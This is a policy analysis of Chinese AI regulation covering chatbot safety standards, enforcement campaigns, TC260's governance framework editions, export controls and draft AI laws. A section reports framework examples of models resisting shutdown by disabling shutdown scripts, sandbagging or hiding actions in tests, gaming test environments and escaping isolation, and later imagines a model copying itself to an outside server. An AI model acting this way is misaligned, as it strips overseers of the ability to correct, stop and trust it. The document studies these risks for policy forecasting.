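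Adding a category for weapons would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose TC260 added one with 20 questions, the minimum for most categories of commercial and personal harm, in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten weapons questions. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all ten would lose one percentage point and could give 90 more bad answers without failing. An average score makes sense for insults or factual errors, where an occasional lapse does limited damage. But even one working recipe for a weapon could be too many, so a useful test would need a separate pass mark for that category.

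The 2024 technical document addressed frontier risks in only one sentence. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test. Bit Wise noticed in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that this sentence was cut from the draft when the document became a national standard, and the final version does not restore it. Perhaps the drafters thought that a duty they couldn't yet test didn't belong in a standard full of pass marks. The deletion is poor evidence that TC260 had lost interest in these risks, because the committee discussed them at much greater length in its Safety Governance Framework of September 2024.

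The standard also dropped the 2024 document's requirement that a company building on someone else's model use one already on file, which some readers had taken as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. It also dropped a duty to assess the supply chain for chips and software. It added checks for backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) and requirements for models that run on a user's device. The pass marks stayed the same. The 2024 document had made its test methods mandatory for anyone claiming to comply, but the standard moved most of them to an appendix "for reference".

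Companies that take this test, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the police ministry. This may explain why a competent developer can reach the pass marks. Companies can run the tests themselves, and Bit Wise heard that almost none hired an outside agency. A dishonest developer could hide unsuitable training data from the regulator. The question banks also do not require red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving.

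Provincial offices offset some of this leniency. They often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to the technology company NetEase, which Bit Wise cites. NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make filing sound difficult. But its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of officials testing models themselves and sending them back for more work.

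### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Once a service is online, officials enforce the rules mainly by removing products and content, and the reported cases rarely mention fines. The largest figures come from the CAC's national campaigns. The first phase of its 2026 campaign on AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). The product count is four times the 3,500 of the 2025 campaign's first phase, but the comparison is rough because "dealt with" may include measures milder than removal.

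The labelling cases came within three months of the rules taking effect. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the CAC announced action against a batch of apps on 25 November 2025. Some had left visible labels off AI-made content or exported files. Others had omitted the hidden labels in file data or put them in the wrong place. Platforms had failed to detect hidden labels or to give users a way to declare AI-made content. The CAC summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the faults by a deadline and removed apps from stores. Bird & Bird's account does not name the apps or mention any fines.

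Labels are easy to police because an inspector can download an app, export a picture and look at the file. Checking whether 98 percent of a model's training data is acceptable requires the company's cooperation. Inspectors can also see impersonation without the company's help. In the same month, the CAC reported that a clean-up of AI imitations of public figures in online marketing had removed more than 8,700 items and acted against more than 11,000 accounts.

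Local offices do some of the more detailed enforcement. In November 2025 the Shanghai office of the CAC reported the results of its "Sword Pujiang" campaign. The office had app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI in violation of the rules, and it reinspected 26 websites that it had told to withdraw functions. It also punished three websites that had refused to correct their faults. These were its first punishments under the Interim Measures, which had been in force for more than two years. Officials did not punish five first-time offenders, whose faults included missing security assessments and functions for ghostwriting academic papers. They told these sites to withdraw the functions and gave them guidance on filing.

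In 2025 Beijing also brought what Merits & Tree lists as the city's first case over a false advertisement made with AI. Such cases don't show how other provinces behave. Local offices may publicise a "first" partly to show their superiors that they are following a national campaign, and a province that reports no cases may be lenient, short of staff or less inclined to publicise its cases.

None of these actions concerned a model's ability to help with weapons or to escape control. They show that regulators can remove a product quickly, but they are less informative about whether officials could recognise a dangerous model, or would remove one made by a company the leadership regards as a national champion.

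### What a forecast has to specify

The rule, the standard and official practice have changed in different ways since 2023. The rule's text became milder in July 2023 and has not changed since. The standard became more detailed over the next two years but lost its sentence on frontier risks. Within a year, officials made filing a condition of launch, and they later sped up the process, at least in Beijing. Shanghai's first penalties under the rule came only in late 2025. Someone who predicted in July 2023 that China would regulate generative AI lightly would have been right about the rule's text but would have underestimated how strictly officials would control public chatbots.

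The softer text may even have helped officials be strict, since its vague wording lets them ask for another round of tests. It also lets them be more lenient when the leadership wants growth. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs, which required no amendment to the rule. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and considering whether to thoroughly review only high-risk models.

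Practice can change within months. The standard took 11 months from draft to publication and another six to take effect, while the CAC's own rules have typically taken about five months from draft to issue. Officials could address frontier risks most quickly by adding questions about weapons to the tests they already run. Ng pointed out in 2024 that they could also ask developers to include such questions in their self-assessments. Outsiders might not notice the change for some time, since the CAC does not publish its questions.

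*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) agrees that current rules mainly target content and security harms, but treats the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 as evidence that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on what models can do. This reads too much into the standard, which measures how often a model gives forbidden answers, not how much it could help a determined person do harm, as a test of dangerous capabilities would. However, the filing system already gives regulators access to public models before launch and a way to delay them, so they would not have to create either from scratch to introduce such tests.

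"Will China require frontier safety tests by the end of 2028?" is a poor forecasting question because it could refer to a binding rule, a standard or actual practice, and the answer could differ for each. A forecaster can check for a binding rule on the CAC's website and for a standard in TC260's publications. Evidence of practice could include a local filing guide in which officials ask for weapons tests, or independent reports from several developers that officials demanded them.

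## How has official Chinese language on catastrophic AI risk changed?

Although TC260 left frontier risks out of its standard for chatbots, it has covered them in its non-binding Safety Governance Framework, publishing a new edition every September since 2024. In the 2024 edition, TC260 described loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI became self-aware. By 2026 it was describing models that had reportedly disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

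### The three editions compared

The 2024 edition sorted risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data or computing equipment, and application risks come from the use or misuse of AI. The 2025 edition added derivative risks, according to an interview in China Daily. These are wider effects on society, and in 3.0 they include the possibility that AI escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the 2024 edition a "declaration" and the 2025 edition an "instruction manual".

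| Subject | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons | Extremists could gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Principles name no weapon but call for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks |
| Cyberattack | – | – | People can order attacks in plain language; agents may attack without an order |
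| Loss of control | Self-aware AI, as an extreme scenario | Humans keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Models that refuse to shut down; a separate principle on preventing loss of control |
| Self-improvement | – | – | AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress |
| Deceiving evaluators | – | – | Models may hide abilities and conceal what they have done |
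| Open-weight models | Little discussion | Flaws spread to later versions; criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
| Risk grading | None | By setting, intelligence and scale | By the same three dimensions |
| Proposed responses | General countermeasures | More than 30 measures, from development to use | Regulatory sandboxes; a risk management framework for agents |

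A dash means that the main published comparisons don't highlight any passage on the subject, though the edition may still mention it. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, credited even the 2024 edition with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

The biggest change in language on weapons came in 2025, with TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's passage on weapons as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it some dual-use knowledge. TC260 was particularly concerned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One remedy it proposed was keeping sensitive data on weapons out of training, which would help only partly because a model can still look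 up documents that were not in its training data.

TC260's treatment of open-weight models has also become more specific. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, but find its remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises closed models too, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Criticising both kinds suits a country whose developers publish the weights of many of their best models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers promote open weights partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them for defence. However, in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the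 state broadcaster's host said that 3.0 explicitly bans certain ways of downloading and using open models.

### Models that hide abilities and resist shutdown

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means each system helps build a better one, which then does the same. TC260 does not predict that humans will lose control of this process, but says the possibility needs "attention and vigilance".

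The most concrete passage comes under inherent risks, in an item on models whose behaviour departs from what their developers expected. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives three examples from industry reports, without naming any developer:

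- Some models refused an instruction to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on working.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited weaknesses in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

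TC260 lists this behaviour alongside hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It classes escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it puts the warning signs among ordinary technical faults, which engineers are supposed to find and fix. TC260 also notes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a problem for China's filing system, which relies on test questions. A model that recognised the questions might answer them safely and then behave differently after launch.

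TC260 describes cyberattacks in a similar way. It expects AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language, while defences that rely on fixed rules fall behind. It then says that an agent with a legitimate task could form the intention to attack by itself, and in severe cases cause widespread incidents without warning. A ban on criminal use would not prevent such an attack, because no person needs to have intended it.

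Agents also have their own appendix, which takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for grading. The main text divides their risks into four groups:

| Group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much access |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker redirects it |
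| Use of tools | An attacker tampers with a tool or with the data it returns |
| Memory | The agent stores false or sensitive information and later acts on it or leaks it |

Companies would want to fix most of these problems anyway, because an agent that leaks passwords is a bad product. Such problems therefore seem more likely to appear in a standard than the rarer danger of an agent that resists its operators.

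One of the main proposals in 3.0 is the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try new technology under conditions controlled by regulators. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write 3.0, said that sandboxes give innovators room to make and correct mistakes, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He also described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Regulators could use a sandbox to study a dangerous model before its release. But its stated purpose is to tolerate mistakes, which is a poor fit for a model whose first serious mistake could kill many people. Promoting innovation remains the "first priority" in the principles of 3.0, although they also require timely action against risks to human survival.

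### How the grading works

TC260 introduced risk grading in version 2.0 of its framework, in 2025. Version 3.0 directs people to grade a risk by dimensions such as where they use the AI, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and then to choose safeguards that match the grade. Sheehan and Singer find the 2025 scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", but TC260 wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it.

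Suppose a Chinese company has published the weights of a frontier model. A power company uses the model as an agent that plans repairs and can send commands to substations, and an education company uses it to answer homework questions. The ratings below are illustrative, not official.

| Dimension | Agent for the power company | Homework helper |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | High: critical infrastructure | Moderate: education, with children as users |
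| Intelligence | High: plans and acts by itself | Moderate: mainly answers questions |
| Scale | Low: 200 engineers | High: 50 million pupils |

A cautious regulator would give the power company's agent the higher overall grade, even though both uses rely on the same underlying model, because one wrong command could cut off power to a city. The agent's small number of users should not count for much when so many other people depend on the result.

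This grading scheme works well for sector regulators but less well for frontier risks. An unreleased model has no customers and no public setting, so it would rate low on two dimensions even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen. Only the intelligence dimension could capture that ability, and a model can be very capable in general without knowing much about pathogens, or the reverse. A grading scheme for frontier risks would need to measure specific dangerous abilities, whatever the model's current use. Regulators would also have to apply it before anyone published the weights, because the developer could not recall the copies afterwards.

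### Who wrote the framework, and what became of it

The CAC guided all three editions, but the bodies that organised the work changed. TC260 led the work on 1.0 and gathered views from across the AI community. For 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, brought together research institutes and companies, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. For 3.0, TC260 organised a group that included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The text is therefore what the regulator's experts and industry could agree on, not a promise by the whole government.

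Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark, China Daily reported. A company that ignored it would break no law, but might have a harder time dealing with regulators.

Some of the framework's contents have reached standards and rules. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. The standards for labelling AI-generated content were final by that autumn, and Sheehan and Singer cite them as evidence that the framework drives standards. Labelling is a weak example, however, because the CAC had already required labels in its 2022 rules on deep synthesis. The framework may still have helped organise the work on the labelling standards.

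Emotional dependence on AI is somewhat better evidence that the framework previews rules, because TC260 included it in version 2.0 about three months before the CAC published its draft on companion services. But the American lawsuits had already drawn Chinese attention to the subject, so the CAC might have acted without the framework.

The planned standard on grading is the one to follow for frontier risks. TC260 invited organisations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework. If the finished standard includes tests for dangerous abilities, it will be the first clear case on record of a frontier risk moving from the framework into a standard. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that frontier risks appeared in technical standards plans early that year, but a planned standard does not yet require developers to pass a test.

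TC260's other guides have been more cautious than the framework about addressing catastrophic risk. One week after version 2.0 of the framework, the committee released a guide to AI emergencies that classifies and grades incidents but, as Concordia AI noted, does not explicitly address frontier risks. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a general guide to using AI safely, lists both CNCERT and the CAC's support centre among its drafters. Because the same bodies work on the framework and on practical guidance, ideas can easily pass between them. So far, ideas about content, data and incident response have reached the practical guidance faster than ideas about catastrophic risk.

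### What China's leaders have said

The framework follows the leadership's language closely in places. TC260 published version 1.0 less than two months after the Third Plenum, the July 2024 Party meeting that called for AI safety oversight. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control lists the same three items in the same order.

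Increasingly senior leaders have also made statements about human control of AI. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported that Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI. Xi warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026. He made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI in his speech at the World AI Conference that July, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. He repeated the call for human control during his visit to Washington in September.

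In the July speech, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which are also two of the framework's categories. DigiChina's contributors see this as a possible sign that he worries about flaws in the design of models as well as misuse. TC260's vocabulary may have reached the speechwriters, which would mean that the committee's technical work has some influence on top leaders. Shared wording alone cannot establish this, since officials often borrow phrases from one another.

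It is also unclear what Xi means by control. AI safety researchers usually mean that people can correct or stop a system whose goals differ from theirs. DigiChina's contributors doubt that China's leaders worry about this problem in the way researchers abroad do. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, so the leadership has its own reasons to care. A Party leader could sincerely call for human control and mean mainly that the state must keep its authority over the technology and the companies that build it.

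### Disagreement among Chinese experts

In a report that Concordia AI described in its coverage of late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very general AI systems might escape control. It ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. The think tank took cyberattacks more seriously in practice. It tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against being used to attack computer systems.

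The ranking makes sense if regulators have few skilled staff and other harms are already happening. But if preparation takes years, regulators who wait until loss of control looks likely may not have time to build tests. Even an unlikely risk can deserve a high ranking when the possible loss is enormous. The ranking also predates 3.0, which was written after reports of models resisting shutdown, so the think tank might now place the risk higher.

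Other Chinese experts treat extreme risks as a present policy problem. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing considered the attention to existential risks one of the most important changes in 2.0. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng Chunlu, 2025), a paper from the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, compares a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl. Weng wants rules built around worst cases, with safety thresholds and backup protections. He was a doctoral student at the time, so the paper is evidence of what people can discuss at the school, not of the Party's position.

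A Chinese computing paper, *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, divides AI safety problems into three levels. At R1, engineers can prove in advance that a system is safe. At R2, they can only discover afterwards that it is unsafe, and at R3 even that discovery is not guaranteed. The paper places current AI below R3 and does not treat it as already out of control, but still proposes a civilisation-level kill switch, along with permission limits, isolation and the ability to reverse an AI system's actions.

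The officials who have to apply the framework seem to have more ordinary worries. 央广网 quoted Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's support centre, on gaps in current oversight, including contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, weak testing of safeguards and poor coordination on data protection, all of which an inspector can look for today. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. One analyst told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that before April 2026, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials had not made up their minds about it.

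### Early drafts of rules, or a message to other audiences?

If the framework previews future rules, a forecaster should expect China to impose legal duties within a few years to address dangerous AI capabilities and loss of control. If it is mainly diplomacy or advice to companies, new versions could repeat the same passages every September without legal effect.

Evidence supports reading this language as diplomacy. TC260 wrote version 1.0 of the framework to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the introduction, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), addresses foreign governments and international organisations as well as companies. All three editions have official English versions. In version 3.0, the drafters also promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing backs, and list export controls by "certain countries" as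 a supply chain risk. Xi also gave his first known warning about AI escaping control at an international conference. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". A government can therefore endorse human control in general and still reject a specific limit on its own developers.

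The timing is better evidence that the framework is aimed at a domestic audience. TC260 released every edition during China's cybersecurity week, an event for Chinese officials, companies and the public. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 could have waited a week in 2025 and presented 2.0 at the United Nations. The 2026 release came shortly before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington, but the annual schedule is enough to explain the date. Much of the content, such as the advice on checking third-party tools and restoring earlier versions of a model, is also too technical to be useful in diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that 2.0 was primarily a domestic roadmap for standards and other regulatory tools.

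However, a domestic roadmap may not lead to binding rules. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new hard law on AI, and that the yearly framework let it keep its influence without doing so. Companies have reasons to want such guidance. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes an industry in urgent need of an overall plan for managing AI safety. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told the state broadcaster that industry bodies could collect examples of good practice and develop them into association standards, some of which could then become industry or national standards. A frontier safety test could become normal practice among large developers this way, long before any ministry required it.

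The domestic reading is more likely, but it supports a forecast of standards better than a forecast of law. The language has also changed faster than the regulatory duties. In two years, TC260 moved from warning about self-aware machines to describing specific failures that a laboratory could test for, but the remedies it proposes for those failures are still much vaguer than its pass marks for chatbots. A standard that included a test for hidden abilities or resistance to shutdown, and defined a failing result, would be stronger evidence of coming regulation than another edition with a longer list of risks.

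## Which Chinese rules could come to bind frontier developers?

The Safety Governance Framework is not binding, so a duty to test or restrain frontier models would have to come from other rules. Two sets of rules already bind AI developers before they offer anything to the public: ethics review, which covers research, and a registration duty for technology exports, which began in October 2026. Neither is known to require a company to check whether its model can help build a weapon or resist its operators. The other possible sources of such a duty are weaker, and one of them, a national AI law, does not exist yet.

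| Route | Force today | Provision that matters | Who controls it | What would activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, October 2026 | Registration is binding; the new control list came out as a draft | Export ban on AI technology for generating malicious code | Commerce and science ministries | A final list that makes clear which models count |
| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding | Second review, by experts, of high-risk projects | MIIT, with nine other bodies | Standards that tell reviewers to check for dangerous abilities |
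| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binds the state, not companies | Promise of stronger risk monitoring and oversight | The legislature; the CAC in practice | A regulation or measures that turn the promise into a company's duty |
| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Directs officials | Standardising how people use agents | CAC, NDRC and others | Agent standards, and a rule that makes them compulsory |
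| AI emergency guide, September 2025 | Guidance | Reporting of significant incidents | TC260 | A category for frontier incidents, and a binding rule that cites the guide |
| Safety benchmark | None | Test scores for large models | MIIT | A regulator that demands a score before release |
| AI law | None | Safety standards for the whole life cycle | State Council and legislature | A bill |
| Court opinion, September 2026 | Guides judges | Higher duty of care for more autonomous AI | Supreme People's Court | A lawsuit |

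### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI, in the fields of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesman told Xinhua that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and that the restrictions should keep AI under human control. This route comes closest to a binding rule about a frontier risk.

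The ministries also attached a duty that took effect the same day, which the CAC had not done with its drafts. Until the revised list is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The duty covers sales of patents and other rights, licences to foreign users, and cases where a technology's owner comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. The ministry based the duty on Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, according to its published answers to reporters. Comments on the list closed on 15 November.

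How much the controls would restrain a frontier developer depends on how its model reaches foreign users. Suppose a Chinese company's model falls in the restricted group because it is very good at finding software flaws. If a bank in Singapore uses the model through an API or an app, the controls do not apply. If the company installs a copy on the bank's own servers, it needs a licence. If it installs the copy on a cloud that it owns abroad, the licence can be automatic. If it publishes the weights, the licence is again close to automatic, and the spokesman said the company can more or less declare the export and go ahead. Technology already in the public domain is exempt.

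This order makes more sense if the ministries mainly want to keep know-how from foreign competitors without hurting China's open-source developers. It would be an odd way to prevent misuse, since the bank is a known customer under contract, while nobody can trace or recall published weights. The rest of the list also suggests that competition is the main concern, since it includes solar panel production and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), designs for stacked AI chips. Before the draft appeared, one DigiChina contributor could not tell whether talk of export controls came from concern about alignment or about leaking technology. The published list serves both aims, which may be why the ministries could agree on it.

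The outright ban on malicious-code technology could matter more than the licences. Any strong coding model can write malware if its safeguards fail. If officials decided that such a model counts as technology for generating malicious code, its developer could not publish the weights. If the ban covers only specialised attack tools, most frontier models fall outside it. The spokesman said that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export, which favours the narrow reading. Less than a week after the notice, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described Zhipu's newest model as downloadable, which also favours that reading.

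Officials had considered something stricter. In July, RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) summarised a Reuters report on meetings where officials and companies discussed licences for frontier models, possibly including open-weight ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites two people involved in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should still be able to download weights. By October, publishing weights had become one of the easiest forms of export. The ministry says it listened to major companies before publishing the draft, so some of the softening that came after publication for CAC rules may have come before it here. But the July talks may only have been exploratory, and no earlier text is public.

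Even a strict final list would regulate only what crosses the border, and a model can cause a catastrophe without leaving China.

### Ethics review

Ethics review applies much earlier, because the 2026 measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects then need a second review by outside experts. An institution can hand the work to a service centre, but Concordia AI explains that Article 11 bars the same centre from carrying out both reviews of one project. In 2023, China's general rules on science ethics already required reviews for certain AI applications during research and development, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

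This route avoids the biggest limit of the Interim Measures, which do not apply until a developer serves the public. A committee could in principle stop a training run, or require a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens before a laboratory expands it. But it might not do so, because its members work for, or are paid by, the organisation that wants to go ahead, and they may associate "ethics" with fairness and consent more readily than with cyberattacks.

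Much will depend on standards that have not yet been issued. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute have announced plans for standards on risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. CAICT is also exploring setting up its own review centre. MIIT was organising trials of ethics review in several cities by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). If one of the planned standards included an instruction for reviewers to look for dangerous capabilities, it would create a duty for frontier developers without a new law, and few people outside the field would notice.

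### Four texts that lack a duty

The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of anything on the list but imposes no duties on companies. The legislature adopted it on 28 October 2025 as Article 20, in a chapter that Concordia AI says outlines general actions by the state. The CAC could cite the article in new measures on frontier models, but it would have to rely on other provisions for heavier penalties.

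The opinions on AI agents are easy to overrate. As policy opinions, they cannot create fines, while the companion rules do carry fines. The lawyer Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups both with the ethics measures as a shift toward "more detailed, operational and risk-based rules", though the three documents differ in force. The agent opinions are enforceable, as some accounts call them, only in the sense that officials answer to their superiors for carrying them out.

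Duties for agents are more likely to come from standards. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, starting with a general security framework. Six of the eight are planned for the next one to two years. Most of the report is about leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. But it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

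TC260's September 2025 emergency guide would be useful if a frontier model caused an accident, though its drafters were planning for other kinds of incidents. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to business and the harm to society. Companies are to prepare response teams and drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend a service if necessary and notify regulators of significant incidents.

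If a model copied itself to an outside server during a test and did nothing else, the incident would fit none of the three categories well, because the model would have produced no illegal content, leaked no personal data and suffered no attack. The incident would also get a low grade, because it caused no lost business or visible social harm. Yet this is the sort of warning a regulator would most want to hear about. A fourth category would fix the gap on paper, but the reporting duty would still have to be written into a binding rule.

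The large-model benchmark being developed in MIIT's field has no legal force either, and it covers data leaks and false answers. MIIT knows how to turn technical work into standards. Its vice minister, Xin Guobin, put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200 in August 2026. The benchmark could become a frontier rule only if someone first added tests of dangerous abilities and a regulator with power over releases, most obviously the CAC, then asked for the scores.

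### The AI law that keeps changing shape

Unlike any of these texts, a statute could set its own penalties, cover models that are never offered to the public, and designate the agency in charge. China's government has been promising a statute, in varying words, since 2023.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans list a draft AI Law for submission to the legislature |
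| May 2025 | The new plan mentions only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" |
| October 2025 | The legislature adds the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law |
| March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong promises faster research on AI legislation |
| April 2026 | Nanjing scholars publish a draft law; two articles in state media argue against a unified law |
| July 2026 | An NDRC spokesman promises to speed up the legislative process for the AI Law |
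| November 2026 | An NDRC official promises faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation |

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the scholars' drafts, argued that the change of wording in 2025 reflected a wider strategy rather than the retreat it resembled. In her account, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the government would add AI clauses to laws already under revision, such as the one on road traffic, issue small regulations quickly where needed, and build toward a comprehensive law later. The Cybersecurity Law amendment that autumn fitted her description, but her account is hard to disprove because it is consistent with any delay in passing the comprehensive law.

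Official language grew firmer again in 2026. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, used the words "AI Law", according to TMTPost. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave more details at a press conference. Caixin reports that Wang promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, alongside the comprehensive law and safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle.

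The phrase "whole life cycle" matters most for frontier developers, because a standard that began at development would apply to training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures exempt. The statement does not specify which risks the standards would cover, whether they would be compulsory or when they would appear. In July the same official had listed data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks as the dangers, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). In November Wang spoke of several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them, according to Sina News' *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026). Those remarks are closer to frontier risk but do not name it. The NDRC also cannot pass a law. The Ministry of Justice vets the State Council's bills, but in March its minister promised only to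 speed up research.

Scholars have filled the gap with their own drafts. Teams led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang at the China University of Political Science and Law each drafted a comprehensive law of about 30 pages. The Nanjing University draft of April 2026 is 13 pages long. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law accompanied by separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. Scholars at Zhejiang University added another proposal in October.

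The Nanjing draft shows how a law could mention grave risks and still fail to cover frontier models. Article 25 prohibits certain uses of AI, including terrorism and harm to national security. This binds people who misuse a model but does not require developers to check beforehand what the model can do. Article 26 defines high-risk activities mostly by field: critical infrastructure, courts, schools, finance and health care. Its only capability-based test lists mass dissemination, automated decisions, deep synthesis, social mobilisation and cross-border spread, which are typical concerns of internet regulation. Article 26 also covers activities that affect life and safety. The draft deliberately leaves such details to later regulations, which could classify training a frontier model as one of these activities.

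Zhou and Zhang have been more direct outside their drafts. In a 2025 *Science* article, they and their co-authors, who included staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, praised China's exemptions for research and open-source models. They also acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks", suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and asked Chinese developers for better evidence of their safety measures. The involvement of employees from two leading developers is notable, but these suggestions are still far from a legal clause.

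A frontier duty would be hardest on developers that release open weights. In a separate essay, Zhang and her colleague He Jiaxin propose exempting open-source developers from some obligations, such as algorithm registration, but only if they make no money from the model, publish more than the weights, and supply a risk assessment and safeguards. Few frontier developers could meet the first condition, since the companies that publish the best Chinese weights also sell access to them. Concordia AI doubts that some of the other conditions, such as monitoring how people use a published model, are technically possible.

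Opponents of a unified law wrote in state media in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Their objection is weaker against a short basic law like Nanjing's than against a long one. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have little influence on what the government did. The drafts are better evidence of which clauses the State Council could choose than of which it will choose.

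### Liability after the harm

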